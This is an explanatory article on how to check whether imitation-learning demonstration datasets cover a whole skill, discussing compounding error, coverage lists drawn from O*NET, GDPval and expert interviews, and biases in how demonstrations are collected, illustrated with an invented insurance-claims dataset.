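# Checking whether demonstration datasets cover a whole skill

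## Demonstrations and the ways they can miss part of a skill

Imitation learning trains an AI system to act as a demonstrator acted. The demonstrator is usually a skilled person but can be another program, and the learning algorithm works from recordings of the demonstrator doing the task. Engineers have used the method for robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs, and more recently for language models that carry out tasks on a computer. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, consider it especially useful where the desired behaviour is hard to express as a score. That same difficulty makes the recordings hard to check, because a checker would ideally compare them with a full description of the skill.

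A demonstration is a record of the situations an expert meets while doing a task once and the action the expert takes in each. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes how to make one for a robot. An operator steers the robot by remote control. At every time step, the operator looks at the scene, chooses a movement and makes the robot perform it, while software stores the situation and the movement as a pair.

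A language model agent reads a task, issues a command to a tool, reads the output and issues the next command. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, train such agents to repair software bugs, where a run can take up to 80 turns of opening files, editing them, running tests and submitting a fix. At turn 30, the agent's input contains all the earlier text, including its own commands and notes, so an early misstep remains in its input for the rest of the run.

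A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions. The expert has one, often without being able to state it, and imitation learning tries to approximate it. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form, pools the situation-action pairs from all the demonstrations and adjusts the policy to predict the recorded action from the situation. When the action is a quantity, such as a joint angle, a common penalty for a wrong prediction is the squared distance from the expert's action. When the action is a choice from a list, the penalty rises as the policy gives the expert's choice a lower probability. The real test is a rollout, a single run in which the trained system acts by itself and faces the consequences of its own actions.

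Authors use the word "demonstration" differently, which matters when reading somebody else's dataset description. Gavenski and colleagues call each pair a demonstration and the whole run a trajectory, so "80,000 demonstrations" may mean 1,000 runs of 80 steps. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) use "demonstrations" only for recordings that include the expert's actions, and use "observations" for recordings that show only how the situation changed.

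### Enough data and the right range of data

For the purpose of checking a dataset, a skill is a range of situations and the acceptable responses to each. Some tasks require the expert's exact path, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out, while others require only the same result, so a situation may have several acceptable responses. Situations that need the same kind of handling form a situation type. To call a dataset complete is to claim that its demonstrations cover every part of the skill that matters for the intended use.

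The number of recordings in a dataset is weak evidence that it covers a whole skill. A robot arm trained on ten thousand recordings of lifting one mug from one spot would probably lift that mug very reliably, but it might still fail to lift a wine glass.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, ran an experiment in which more recordings of the same kind stopped helping, but recordings from a different part of the skill's range still did. They trained a small language model to fix software issues by imitating a larger one, and tested it on 100 real issues as the training set grew. When they used only recordings of the larger model, the success rate rose to 20% and then fell to 19%. It reached 26% with the same number of training samples taken from runs in which the small model took some of the turns itself and the larger one supplied the right action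 throughout. The fall from 20% to 19% is a difference of one issue, so it may well be noise. The difference between the two methods looks more reliable, because it reappeared on a fuller set of 466 issues (22.9% against 27.3%) and was wider for a second model twice the size.

### Four kinds of gap

The simplest gap is a situation that no demonstration contains. In *Stable-BC* (2024), a robot learns air hockey by behaviour cloning from human play. When the puck arrives at an angle or speed absent from the demonstrations, the robot misses it. This gap is easy to overlook because situations that a person would treat as the same, such as a puck arriving slightly faster, can be very different for a policy.

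A dataset can also contain every situation but in the wrong proportions. The proportions should match the target distribution, which is how often each situation occurs where the system will be used. Behaviour cloning fits the most frequent situations most closely, and it counts steps rather than runs, so one long run can outweigh many short ones. Lauffer and colleagues found this problem in runs used as training data that a weaker model had begun and a stronger one had finished. In some, the agent issued the same command three times in a row, or read files in small pieces at least twenty times without doing anything else. All of these runs had ended in a fix that passed the tests.

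For the smaller of their two models, such runs made up 8.46% of the data. Training with these runs included lowered the share of test problems the model solved from 13.3% to 11%, while training without them raised it to 17%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency, since endless re-reading is poor practice however often it appears. But Lauffer and colleagues attribute the damage to repetition, because a long string of nearly identical steps has a disproportionate influence on the model.

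Demonstrations can also lack recoveries from mistakes, because skilled experts rarely need them. Lauffer and colleagues print a run in which the weaker model spent 29 turns failing to find the source of a bug. The stronger model then took over, found it, and wrote and tested a patch that solved the problem. Had the stronger model worked alone from the start, it would probably never have been in that situation, and no recording would show how to recover from it. The problem can be worse for a robot, because a failed attempt may leave objects in places where the original plan no longer works.

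The same study measured how far trained models diverge from their expert. Two models trained by behaviour cloning on a stronger model's runs worked on ten problems, 50 runs each, and the researchers converted the history at each turn into a point in a numerical space. The distance between the models' points and the expert's dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that. Random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed close together throughout. Ten problems is a small sample, but the pattern fits the explanation that the demonstrations resemble what the model faces less and less as a run goes on. The usual remedy is to have the expert correct the learner's own runs during training.

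Finally, the expert may have used a cue that the recording lacks. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass, its friction or its contact with the gripper uncertain. Suppose an operator knows which mugs are full because she filled them. She grips a full mug with 12 newtons and an empty one with 4 (the figures are invented). The mugs look the same on the robot's camera, so the recordings contain two different actions for what appears to be one situation. With equal numbers of each, behaviour cloning under the squared penalty learns the average, 8 newtons, which she never used and which may let a full mug slip. Another ten thousand recordings from the same camera would only make the estimate of that average more precise. Counting situations would not reveal the problem either, because the dataset includes both full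 and empty mugs.

### Why a small gap can cost much

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the cases a system meets in use come from the same source as its training cases. Every policy breaks this assumption because its actions help determine the next situation. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that when a policy errs, it leaves the situations in the demonstrations, which makes it more likely to err again and move further from them. Researchers call the mismatch covariate shift and the result compounding error.

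Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short derivation of how bad this can get. Let a task have H steps, let the policy err with probability e at each step while it is still on course, and let every step off course cost 1. The first error falls on step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t − 1), since the policy must get t − 1 steps right and then one wrong. If it never finds its way back, it loses that step and all later ones, H − t + 1 in total. Multiplying the two and adding up over all t gives the expected loss:

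eH + e(1 − e)(H − 1) + … + e(1 − e)^(H − 1)

This sum is at most e times H squared. One factor of H comes from the number of steps where an error can occur, and the other from the number of steps a single error can spoil. The sum also cannot exceed H, because there are only H steps to lose.

If the demonstrations omit one situation that occurs at one step in a hundred, and the policy always gets that situation wrong but everything else right, then e is 0.01.

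| Steps in the task (H) | Expected steps lost if the policy recovers at once | Expected steps lost if it never recovers | Upper limit (e times H squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 16 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 25.3 | 64 |

Doubling the task length doubles the loss in the second column and multiplies the loss in the third by about three and a half. At 80 steps, the policy loses nearly a third of the task because of a gap that accounts for one step in a hundred. The policy would score 100% in every row if tested on the expert's recorded steps, because those steps don't include the one situation it gets wrong.

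The third column is a worst case, and researchers disagree about how often real tasks come near it. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) observes that practitioners have often found plain behaviour cloning effective, and suggests that tasks fall into regimes of differing difficulty. In the easiest regime, the policy can represent the expert's rule exactly, and its error rate can go to zero with unlimited data. According to the paper, the benchmarks popular at the time all belonged to this regime, so good scores on them were weak evidence about harder tasks.

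Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the loss grows only in proportion to H under three conditions: the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner's policy applies one rule at every step and can represent the expert's, and training uses the probability-based penalty described above. If the total reward for a run also stays within a fixed range, the loss need not grow with H at all. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, their trained policies did no worse as the runs got longer. Rajaraman and colleagues had proved that in general no learner can avoid the H squared factor for a given number of demonstrations, but their worst case allows the right rule to differ from step to step.

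This result offers some reassurance to someone who worries that a dataset has too few recordings. It offers much less to someone who worries about a gap, because Foster and colleagues assume that the demonstrations are runs of the expert in the same environment, with the same mix of starting situations, that the trained system will face. A dataset that leaves out a class of cases violates that assumption.

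Tasks with continuous actions, such as steering or gripping, may be harder. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that error in these tasks can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the physical system is stable on its own. It also offers preliminary evidence that expert data with good coverage, here meaning a wide enough range of the system's states, prevents the problem even when the system is unstable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also describes errors as compounding less when actions are discrete. Foster and colleagues' walking task had continuous actions but showed no exponential growth in error, so such growth is possible but not inevitable.

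For any task, it is useful to ask how much damage one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, which Foster and colleagues call recoverability. A mistyped search wastes only a turn, but deleting a file with no backup may ruin the whole run, because the expert can do little to fix it.

### An invented dataset of insurance claims

In an invented example, an insurer wants a language model agent to handle claims and has recorded its staff doing the work. Of the 1,000 demonstrations, 900 show routine claims, 80 show disputed claims and 20 show suspected fraud. Each demonstration follows one claim from first notice to closed file. It stores what the handler had on screen at each step and the action the handler then took: requesting a document, approving or refusing a payment, or referring the file to an investigator. The handlers labeled the claims themselves, so any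 fraud they didn't notice is labeled routine.

Suspected fraud makes up 2% of the demonstrations in this dataset, but it may make up a much larger share of the steps. If a routine claim takes 5 steps, a disputed one 15 and a suspected fraud 40, behaviour cloning trains on 4,500 routine steps, 1,200 disputed steps and 800 suspected-fraud steps, and the last group is about 12% of the total. Neither figure measures how common fraud will be among the claims the agent receives, so the insurer has to find that out elsewhere.

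These invented files could have other gaps. All 20 fraud cases might involve cars, with no staged burglaries. Experienced handlers seldom pay the wrong person, so the files may contain no example of recovering a mistaken payment. And a handler who grew suspicious during a phone call may have recorded only the time of the call and the referral that followed. An agent can learn from this that some calls lead to referrals, but not which ones.

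Errors caused by these gaps would compound. Suppose the agent mistakes a staged burglary for a routine claim at its second step and approves a payment at its fourth. From then on it is working on a file that no handler produced, and the one action that would help, stopping the payment, appears in none of the 1,000 demonstrations. Whether 20 fraud cases are too few depends on how many kinds of fraud the insurer encounters, so counting the recordings is not enough to tell.

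## Describing the range of a skill without a full specification

Coverage is the fraction of situations a competent person must be able to handle that appear in the dataset. Measuring it requires a list of those situations. Few occupations have one, so the person checking a dataset usually has to draft it from occupational task lists, logs of real work, interviews with experts, and inventories of the conditions that vary from case to case. Each of these sources has gaps, but the gaps are mostly different.

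The drafter has to decide early what unit to list. In the invented claims dataset, the unit could be a whole file, such as a staged burglary, or a moment within a file, such as a change of bank details just after approval. Whole files are easier to count, but a list of files would leave out moments such as the discovery of a mistaken payment. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, cut recorded test drives into segments, for instance by region of the map, and classify each segment separately. An insurer could similarly cut its files at each decision.

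### Task lists and work logs

O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, lists the tasks of hundreds of occupations and rates how important each task is and how often workers do it. It is useful for checking a dataset's coverage mainly because nobody involved in collecting the demonstrations wrote it.

O*NET, the standard occupation list, omits some of the tasks workers do. According to Market Business News' *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, a Stanford project called TaskNet interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and condensed their accounts into 202 task statements. Of these, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and another 58 refined an existing entry. The researchers then compared both lists with reports from workers whose accounts they had not used to build TaskNet. O*NET covered 79% of the tasks those workers reported and TaskNet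 covered 89%, so even the list built from interviews missed about a tenth. The study covered only six occupations, and the workers may have forgotten to report some of what they do.

A task list is also much coarser than a list of situations. A single entry such as "investigate suspicious claims" would cover both a staged burglary and an inflated repair bill. O*NET's frequency ratings don't give the target distribution directly either. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, convert the ratings for 12,495 tasks into shares of each job, but those shares represent working time only if all the tasks in an occupation take equally long. In the invented claims example, a suspected fraud takes eight times as many steps as a routine claim.

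Logs record what people did, including odd cases that nobody would think to list. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) combined logs with a task list by using a language model to match 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot to O*NET's work activities. Such matching can lose detail that a coverage check needs. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed workers instead, observes that measures based on chat logs tend to put conversations into generic activities common to many occupations. For example, a letter refusing a disputed claim might be classed as "writing correspondence".

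Logs can also include work that a single occupation's task list would omit. Qazinform's *AI Is blurring job boundaries, OpenAI study finds* describes an analysis of more than 800,000 work messages to ChatGPT, in which 16.8% of requests concerned tasks from occupations other than the user's. The share rose to 43.5% when the researchers excluded routine activities such as writing emails. These figures probably overstate how much ordinary work crosses occupations, since people may turn to a chatbot more often for tasks they were never trained to do.

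Logs are most misleading when they come from the same system as the demonstrations. If the insurer's software opens a file only after a phone call, claims that staff settle during the call appear in neither the logs nor the demonstrations, and coverage measured against those logs would look excellent despite this gap.

### What GDPval sampled and what it left out

OpenAI's GDPval is a test of AI models on professional work, not a training set, but it is useful here because its designers documented how they got from a whole economy to a list of tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. It then ranked the occupations in each sector by total pay and kept the top five that were mainly digital. Retail trade ended up with four, for a total of 44 occupations.

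GDPval counted an occupation as mainly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its O*NET tasks by weight. A language model labeled each task as digital or not, and each task's weight was the average of its ratings for frequency, importance and relevance. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work and matched them to O*NET entries. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and a public subset has 220.

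Each of these choices excludes some work. Ranking occupations by total pay drops small ones, no matter how much harm their mistakes can do. In OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the five occupations for finance and insurance are customer service representatives, analysts, financial managers, personal advisers and sales agents, which leaves out claims handlers. The health care list includes nurses, but the test covers only the work they do at a computer.

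Patwardhan and colleagues also exclude tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge (know-how people can't put into words), personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. Claims handling normally involves at least three of these. They also supply the full context for each task, whereas professionals often have to work out what the task is. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints such as where to find the data. Working out the task was evidently part of the skill, and the standard instructions had largely removed the need to do it.

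Expert graders gave the tasks in the public subset an average of 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness. This is good evidence that each task resembles real work, but not that the tasks together cover the range of that work, since a thousand typical, routine claims would also score well.

OpenAI has since built a second version for internal use. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes GDPval v2 as a test of longer assignments, drawn from projects in consulting, finance and design. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to build a benchmark on shares of GDP or on O*NET's occupations, as the original GDPval did, if the aim is to track the most advanced models. They deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. Their choice of sectors may well suit their purpose, but the benchmark would be no use to an insurer, who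 needs a denominator that fits the job the system will do.

### What experts leave out

Interviews can reveal parts of a skill that lists and logs miss, but experts are poor at describing their own work. With practice, much of a skill becomes automatic, and people stop noticing the steps they take. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for recovering those steps. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists several, including observation, asking experts to think aloud, interviews with probing questions, and reviews of critical incidents.

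Richard Clark, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, has worked with surgeons to study how much such descriptions omit. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports one measurement from that university. The researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, and afterwards interviewed them about it. They also recruited three more surgeons for a cognitive task analysis and drew up a reference list of 46 steps. They then checked how much of that list each teacher had mentioned.

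| Kind of step | Steps on the reference list | Average number omitted while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The teachers often mentioned an action without explaining how to do it, and they gave that explanation for only 13% of the actions on the list. In the interviews, they recalled an average of 20 of the 46 steps without help and 31 once the interviewer probed.

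A single well-interviewed expert still missed about a third of the list. If each expert independently overlooked any given step with probability 0.34, three experts together would miss about 4% of the steps (0.34³), or two out of 46. The real gain is probably smaller, because people with the same training tend to automate the same steps and so forget to mention them.

The study is small, with three teachers and one short procedure. Its reference list also came from surgeons, so any step that none of them put into words is not among the 46, and the true number of omissions could be higher. In *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, Yates, Feldon and Clark report that experts generally omit about 70% of decisions when describing a complex task. The 73% here is consistent with that figure but is based on only five decisions.

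The missing steps may matter, since trainees seem to do better when their teaching draws on cognitive task analysis. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis that found an advantage of 0.87 standard deviations. But Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, note that earlier comparisons did not separate the source of the content from the design of the teaching, so the extra steps may explain only part of the advantage.

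These omissions leave more gaps in the list than in the recordings. A surgeon who forgets to mention a step will still perform it on film, and a checker can add it to the list after watching. This works only for situations that arose during filming. For the rest, the checker depends on what experts can be prompted to describe.

The choice of interviewees also matters a great deal. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* analysed a vertebroplasty, in which surgeons inject cement into a vertebra, and identified 21 sub-steps for surgeons, 20 for nurses and 22 for anaesthetists. Surgeons and nurses had 18 in common, but anaesthetists shared only 5 with either group. Ten more interviews with surgeons would probably have revealed little of the anaesthetists' work. An insurer would likewise want to interview fraud investigators, phone staff and complaints staff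 as well as claims handlers.

The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* offers a usable model for the interview questions. It recommends going through the procedure step by step, usually with more than 15 experts, though the number can depend on when further interviews stop producing new information. At each step, the interviewer asks for missing information, examples of good and bad performance, and errors the expert has made or seen. Other questions cover the hardest parts, common reasons for having to intervene again, and how the required skills may change. The questions about errors are especially valuable because the answers can add the recoveries that demonstrations tend to lack. The framework allows three to six months for this process, which is longer than many dataset projects will want to spend.

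### Conditions that vary

Experts seldom mention a difference that doesn't change what they do. A robot arm operator lifts a mug the same way at noon and at dusk, so she has no reason to mention the lighting, but a policy that works from camera images may fail when the light changes. A factor taxonomy addresses this by listing the conditions that can vary, grouped by kind, and the range of each that the system will meet.

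For robot manipulation, the groups might be the object (shape, weight, surface, position), the scene (lighting, background, clutter, table height), the equipment (gripper, camera angle) and the instruction. It helps to note which factors change the correct action and which change only the input. A heavier mug needs a firmer grip, but a brighter lamp should not change what the policy does. Both belong on the list, though only the weight is likely to come up in an interview. Claims have similar factors, such as document type, scan quality and the language the customer writes in.

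Factor lists tend to describe how a scene starts rather than what happens in it. It is easy to list "wet mug" under surface and forget "mug slips halfway up." The lists also don't show how common each value is, so they need to be combined with logs.

In automated driving, engineers set the limits of the skill with an operational design domain, which states the conditions, such as road types and weather, under which a system is meant to work. If the domain excludes snow, the dataset does not need examples of normal driving in snow. But snow can start falling during a drive, so the dataset should still include examples of noticing it and handing over control or stopping safely.

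An operational design domain is too general to serve as a list of situations, so Schallau and colleagues add features that software can detect in a recording. In their example, a car waits at a stop sign to turn left at a T-junction on a sunny day, while another car approaches and a pedestrian crosses the road the first car will turn onto. Each of these facts is a feature. A formal rule tests whether the feature holds in a segment of the recording, or for most of it. The features form a tree that rules out impossible combinations, such as overtaking where there is only one lane. Each remaining combination is a class of scenario, and the number of classes grows quickly as features are added.

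A manipulation robot can have similar limits, such as handling only rigid objects under two kilograms on an indoor table. The danger is that a developer who sees a gap in the data will redraw the limits to exclude it. Narrowing the limits is legitimate if the system's actual use narrows too. A checker should therefore ask when the developer set the limits and compare them with how the system is sold. Where the law requires a stated intended purpose, the checker should compare the limits with that as well.

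### How finely to divide the range

The same dataset can look complete or incomplete depending on how finely the list divides the skill. Suppose all 20 suspected frauds in the invented claims dataset involve cars, while its routine and disputed claims come from all four of the insurer's lines of business.

| How the checker divides the claims (invented figures) | Types on the list | Types present in the dataset | Coverage, counting types |
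|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, disputed or suspected fraud | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Also by car, home, travel or liability insurance | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Also by five kinds of document, four ways of reporting a claim and six regions | 1,440 | at most 580 | at most 40% |

The gap is invisible in the three-way division. With twelve types it is easy to see, because the three empty types are fraud in home, travel and liability insurance. With 1,440 types, at least 860 are empty, and the important ones are hard to find among them. Any dataset with this mix of 1,000 files would leave at least that many empty, because 80 disputed claims can fill at most 80 types and 20 frauds at most 20.

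GDPval's measured coverage also depends on how finely the work is divided. Its 220 public tasks cover 71.4% of the 35 skills in O*NET and 63.4% of its 41 broad work activities, but only 14.15% of the 1,470 specific tasks for the occupations included. All three percentages are correct, but a reader who sees only one could misjudge the dataset's coverage.

It is reasonable to split a type when an expert would handle its two halves differently, when mistakes in one half are much more serious, or when there is reason to think a trained system would perform worse on one half. Most claims would not need splitting by region unless the law differs between regions. Finer types also need more data, and researchers have measured this effect.

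Another limit is how reliably people or software can label the cases. In *CDT*, Mo, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a list of language-model skills for measuring instruction datasets. They split "induction" into three abilities because the label was broad enough to fit very different instructions, and merged similar subject areas because overlaps, such as the one between business and marketing, made labels ambiguous. Even so, the software they trained to assign subject areas matched its reference labels only 81.2% of the time. At that error rate, a few mislabelled cases can make a rare type look present when it isn't.

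If the types are nested, a checker doesn't have to choose a single level of detail. The checker can report coverage for three broad types and for the twelve narrower types within them, and divide further only where errors are expensive. The insurer would probably need many types of fraud and few types of routine claim.

### Drafting the list twice

Any one team will have blind spots, and the easiest way to find some of them is to have another team do the same work independently.

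1. Write down the intended use, its limits and the unit to count, and date the document before anyone examines what the demonstrations contain.
2. Give this document to two teams with different experts, including some from outside the organisation that collected the data. Where possible, give them logs from different offices or years. They should not see each other's drafts.
3. Have each team write, for every situation type, a rule for what belongs to it, an example, and the acceptable responses.
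4. Ask a third person to match the two lists by their rules, since the names may mislead. Then have both teams sort the same hundred real cases, to see whether they apply the matched rules alike.
5. Keep every type that only one team found, unless it duplicates another or falls outside the limits.
6. Try the merged list on fresh cases that neither team has used, as the TaskNet researchers did, and count the cases that fit nowhere.
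7. Fix the merged list before measuring coverage, and record the date and reason for every later change.

Suppose one team lists 24 types of fraud, another lists 27, and 18 types appear on both lists. The merged list has 33 types. The first team missed nine of them and the second missed six, and neither could have known this from its own list.

Closer agreement between teams wouldn't prove that the list is complete. Two teams that start from O*NET will both miss whatever it omits. In the vertebroplasty study, a team of surgeons and a team of nurses would have agreed on 18 of about 20 sub-steps, but both lists omitted 17 of the anaesthetists' 22. The researchers also used one name for sub-steps in which each profession did different work, such as injecting the cement, so the shared entries were less alike than they looked. Teams can also agree on which types exist without knowing how often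 each one occurs. In the invented insurance example, neither team would list a fraud scheme that nobody at the insurer has ever detected.

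## Finding bias in how the demonstrations were collected

Collection is biased when it makes some situations more or less common in a dataset than they are in real use. The collection programmes of 2026 show how this happens. Many gather egocentric video, which workers film with a camera worn on the head or body. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) and *RoboCap-10k* (Hughes, Ali and colleagues, 2026) each describe such a dataset. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang) and *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) report on companies that buy footage from gig workers. Mercor, a start-up that pays professionals to help train AI models, appears in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

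| Programme | Who supplies the material | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| HubEgo-100K | 12,227 people filming their own work | 10,124 hours |
| RoboCap-10k | Workers on paid shifts in 11 countries | 10,000 hours |
| Micro1 | About 4,000 people in 71 countries, mostly filming chores | Over 160,000 hours a month |
| Memories.ai | Gig workers with small wearable cameras | Over 1 million hours in its first month of testing |
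| Mercor | 30,000 contractors | Over $4 million in pay a day |

These are the organisers' own figures, and they measure hours or money. To learn which situations were recorded, a checker has to trace how each recording was made.

### Who demonstrates, and what they do

Recruitment favours people who have spare time or need the money. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* describes professionals who turned to Mercor during long job searches. Applicants must pass a video interview conducted by an AI, which probably favours people who are good at describing their work over people who are only good at doing it. One recruit answered an advertisement for a video editor and has spent about six months captioning clips and rating generated videos. A dataset description could truthfully say that video editors produced this material, even though the material shows no editing.

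A paid demonstrator may not be an expert. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) interviewed a 24-year-old in India who films her housework for about $2.60 an hour. She had never been expected to do chores growing up, so her mother had to teach her first. Her recordings may contain more slips and corrections than an expert's, which could be useful, but a buyer should know that a beginner made them.

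People who object to recording drop out of the data if they can. Truthout's *Indian Workers Are Resisting Efforts to Train Their AI Robot Replacements* describes tailors who pried open their head cameras to find out what they recorded. Those who remain may work differently on camera. Dagens' *Cameras strapped to factory workers' heads*, summarising a Guardian investigation of six Indian factories, reports that workers became more conscious of pauses and mistakes. Some workplaces also used footage to rank workers and estimate their idle time, which gives people a good reason to avoid struggling on film.

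The choice of tasks can also bias the data. Micro1 gives its contractors a list of chores but encourages them to film anything they would like a robot to do for them. This favours chores that people dislike and can easily film alone. Micro1's head of robotics data told Yang that the company hadn't yet covered human interactions.

Demonstration tasks for professional work often begin after the hardest part is over. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* follows a school social worker in Florida who writes tasks for Mercor based on fictional cases. In one, the model must write a child's developmental history from a file that already contains notes of interviews with the parents and the child. She estimates that about 70% of effective social work lies in human contact, but the file contains only what somebody wrote down afterwards.

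### Places and sensors

Objectways, an Indian data company, films some chores in a mock three-bedroom house. To show why location matters, a manager there told NPR that a robot trained on the steel plates common in India might grip hard and drop one without harm, but the same grip could shatter an American ceramic plate. Most of the company's customers are in the United States, yet its founder told Yang that recording there can cost three times as much per hour as in India or Vietnam. The price difference therefore encourages companies to collect data away from the homes where the robots will work first.

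Even local footage can come from atypical rooms. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava and Sigamany, 2026) reports that a staffing company films vendors at their own stalls but also hires people to work in private Airbnbs. A rented flat is unlikely to have the complications of a lived-in home, such as a sleeping toddler or a half-repaired tap.

The sensor also determines how much of the work is recorded. Customers of Memories.ai ask for wrist cameras because a head camera can miss the moment when a hand touches an object. Egocentric-10K, a public dataset of 10,000 hours of factory work, lacks matching records of hand position or movement (*Zeva-Ego*, 2026). The video shows the situations, but anyone using it for behaviour cloning must first estimate the actions.

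Hughes and colleagues avoid this problem by recording every hour with the same type of six-camera hat, which lets their software track hands to within centimetres. But anything the hat doesn't capture will be missing from all 10,000 hours.

Office recordings have the same weakness. According to iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*, which draws on Reuters' reporting, Meta installed software on its US-based staff's computers to collect clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. The software ran only on work-related apps and websites, so the data would not include a conversation in the corridor.

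### What gets thrown away

The founder of Objectways told Yang that only about half the footage his contractors submit is usable. The loss would be harmless if it were random, but it probably isn't, because cramped, dark or hurried work is harder to film well.

Privacy rules can remove whole classes of work from a dataset. Toohey (2026) reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* that, after protests, Meta let staff pause recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Mathur (2026) explains in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* that the pauses were for sensitive tasks, and that staff had worried about passwords, immigration documents and card details. The pauses were reasonable, but a model trained on the remaining data would have few examples of how people handle such material.

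Meta suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that the recordings were accessible across the company. Mathur reports that participation would be optional if the programme returned, which would add self-selection to the other gaps. Whether the gaps affected any model is unclear. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* reports that a manager said the latest models hadn't used the data, and that Meta's technology chief said the data had been more useful than expected.

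The most predictable loss comes from keeping only successful runs. A recovery can only follow a mistake, and runs with mistakes fail more often. Suppose an operator tries to lift a mug 1,000 times, slips in 200 attempts and recovers in half of those. Slips occur in 20% of her attempts but in only 11% of her 900 successes. The remaining recoveries also tend to follow milder slips, since worse ones more often end in failure. Almost no recoveries remain if the collector also rejects slow runs, or if the operator starts again whenever something goes wrong because she expects the run to be rejected.

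*F4R* (2026) describes a robot training system with a filter of this kind. The system generates simulated runs from earlier successes, and the robot learns to imitate only the runs that succeed. The failed runs remain available for a separate stage in which the robot learns by trial and error.

*EgoRecovery* (2026) measured how much such filtering can hurt a robot's ability to recover from failure. Robots trained on 50 successful robot runs never recovered from the failed positions in its test, and adding 300 successful human demonstrations left the recovery rate at 0%. Adding 50 robot recoveries raised it to 52.5%, while adding 300 human recoveries without any robot recoveries raised it to only 8.8%. The test positions varied, but they belonged to the same family of failures as the robot recoveries used in training. The results therefore show that a robot can learn the recoveries it is shown,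 but not how it would handle other kinds of failure.

### Tabulating where the recordings came from

The easiest check is a provenance table with a row for every recording. Each row should list the demonstrator, how the collector found and paid them, who chose the task, the place, the time, the device and the outcome. *HubEgo-100K* is a good model for summarizing the table. It counts 15,548 environments in 11 types of setting, 56 types of task and 56 phone models. It also reports that 49.0% of the hours come from the afternoon and 7.3% from the night, and that iOS devices recorded 95.3% of the hours.

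Cross-tabulating the columns can reveal patterns that the totals hide. If one of the 12,227 contributors had filmed most of the night work, the totals above would not show it.

The table should also include recordings that the collector discarded, with the reason for each. In the invented insurance example, suppose the insurer recorded 1,360 files and dropped any that were still open after 60 days.

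| Type of claim (invented figures) | Files recorded | Files kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,100 | 900 | 82% |
| Disputed | 160 | 80 | 50% |
| Suspected fraud | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Suspected fraud made up 7% of the files the insurer recorded but only 2% of those it kept. Recovering the 80 discarded fraud files would correct this better than any statistical adjustment to the 20 that remain.

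### Comparing the dataset with real work

A provenance table only reveals a bias if the checker knows what the proportions should be. That requires a reference sample, a random selection of cases from the place where the system will work. Someone outside the collection team should draw it, preferably from a different source, such as the insurer's payment ledger. One group of people should then sort both the demonstration files and the reference files by the same rules, without knowing which set each file came from. This sorting matters for claims because the handlers labeled their own files.

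Suppose a reference sample of 500 claims is 70% routine, 20% disputed and 10% suspected fraud. At those rates, 1,000 random files would contain about 100 suspected frauds, give or take 10. The dataset has only 20, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the shortfall.

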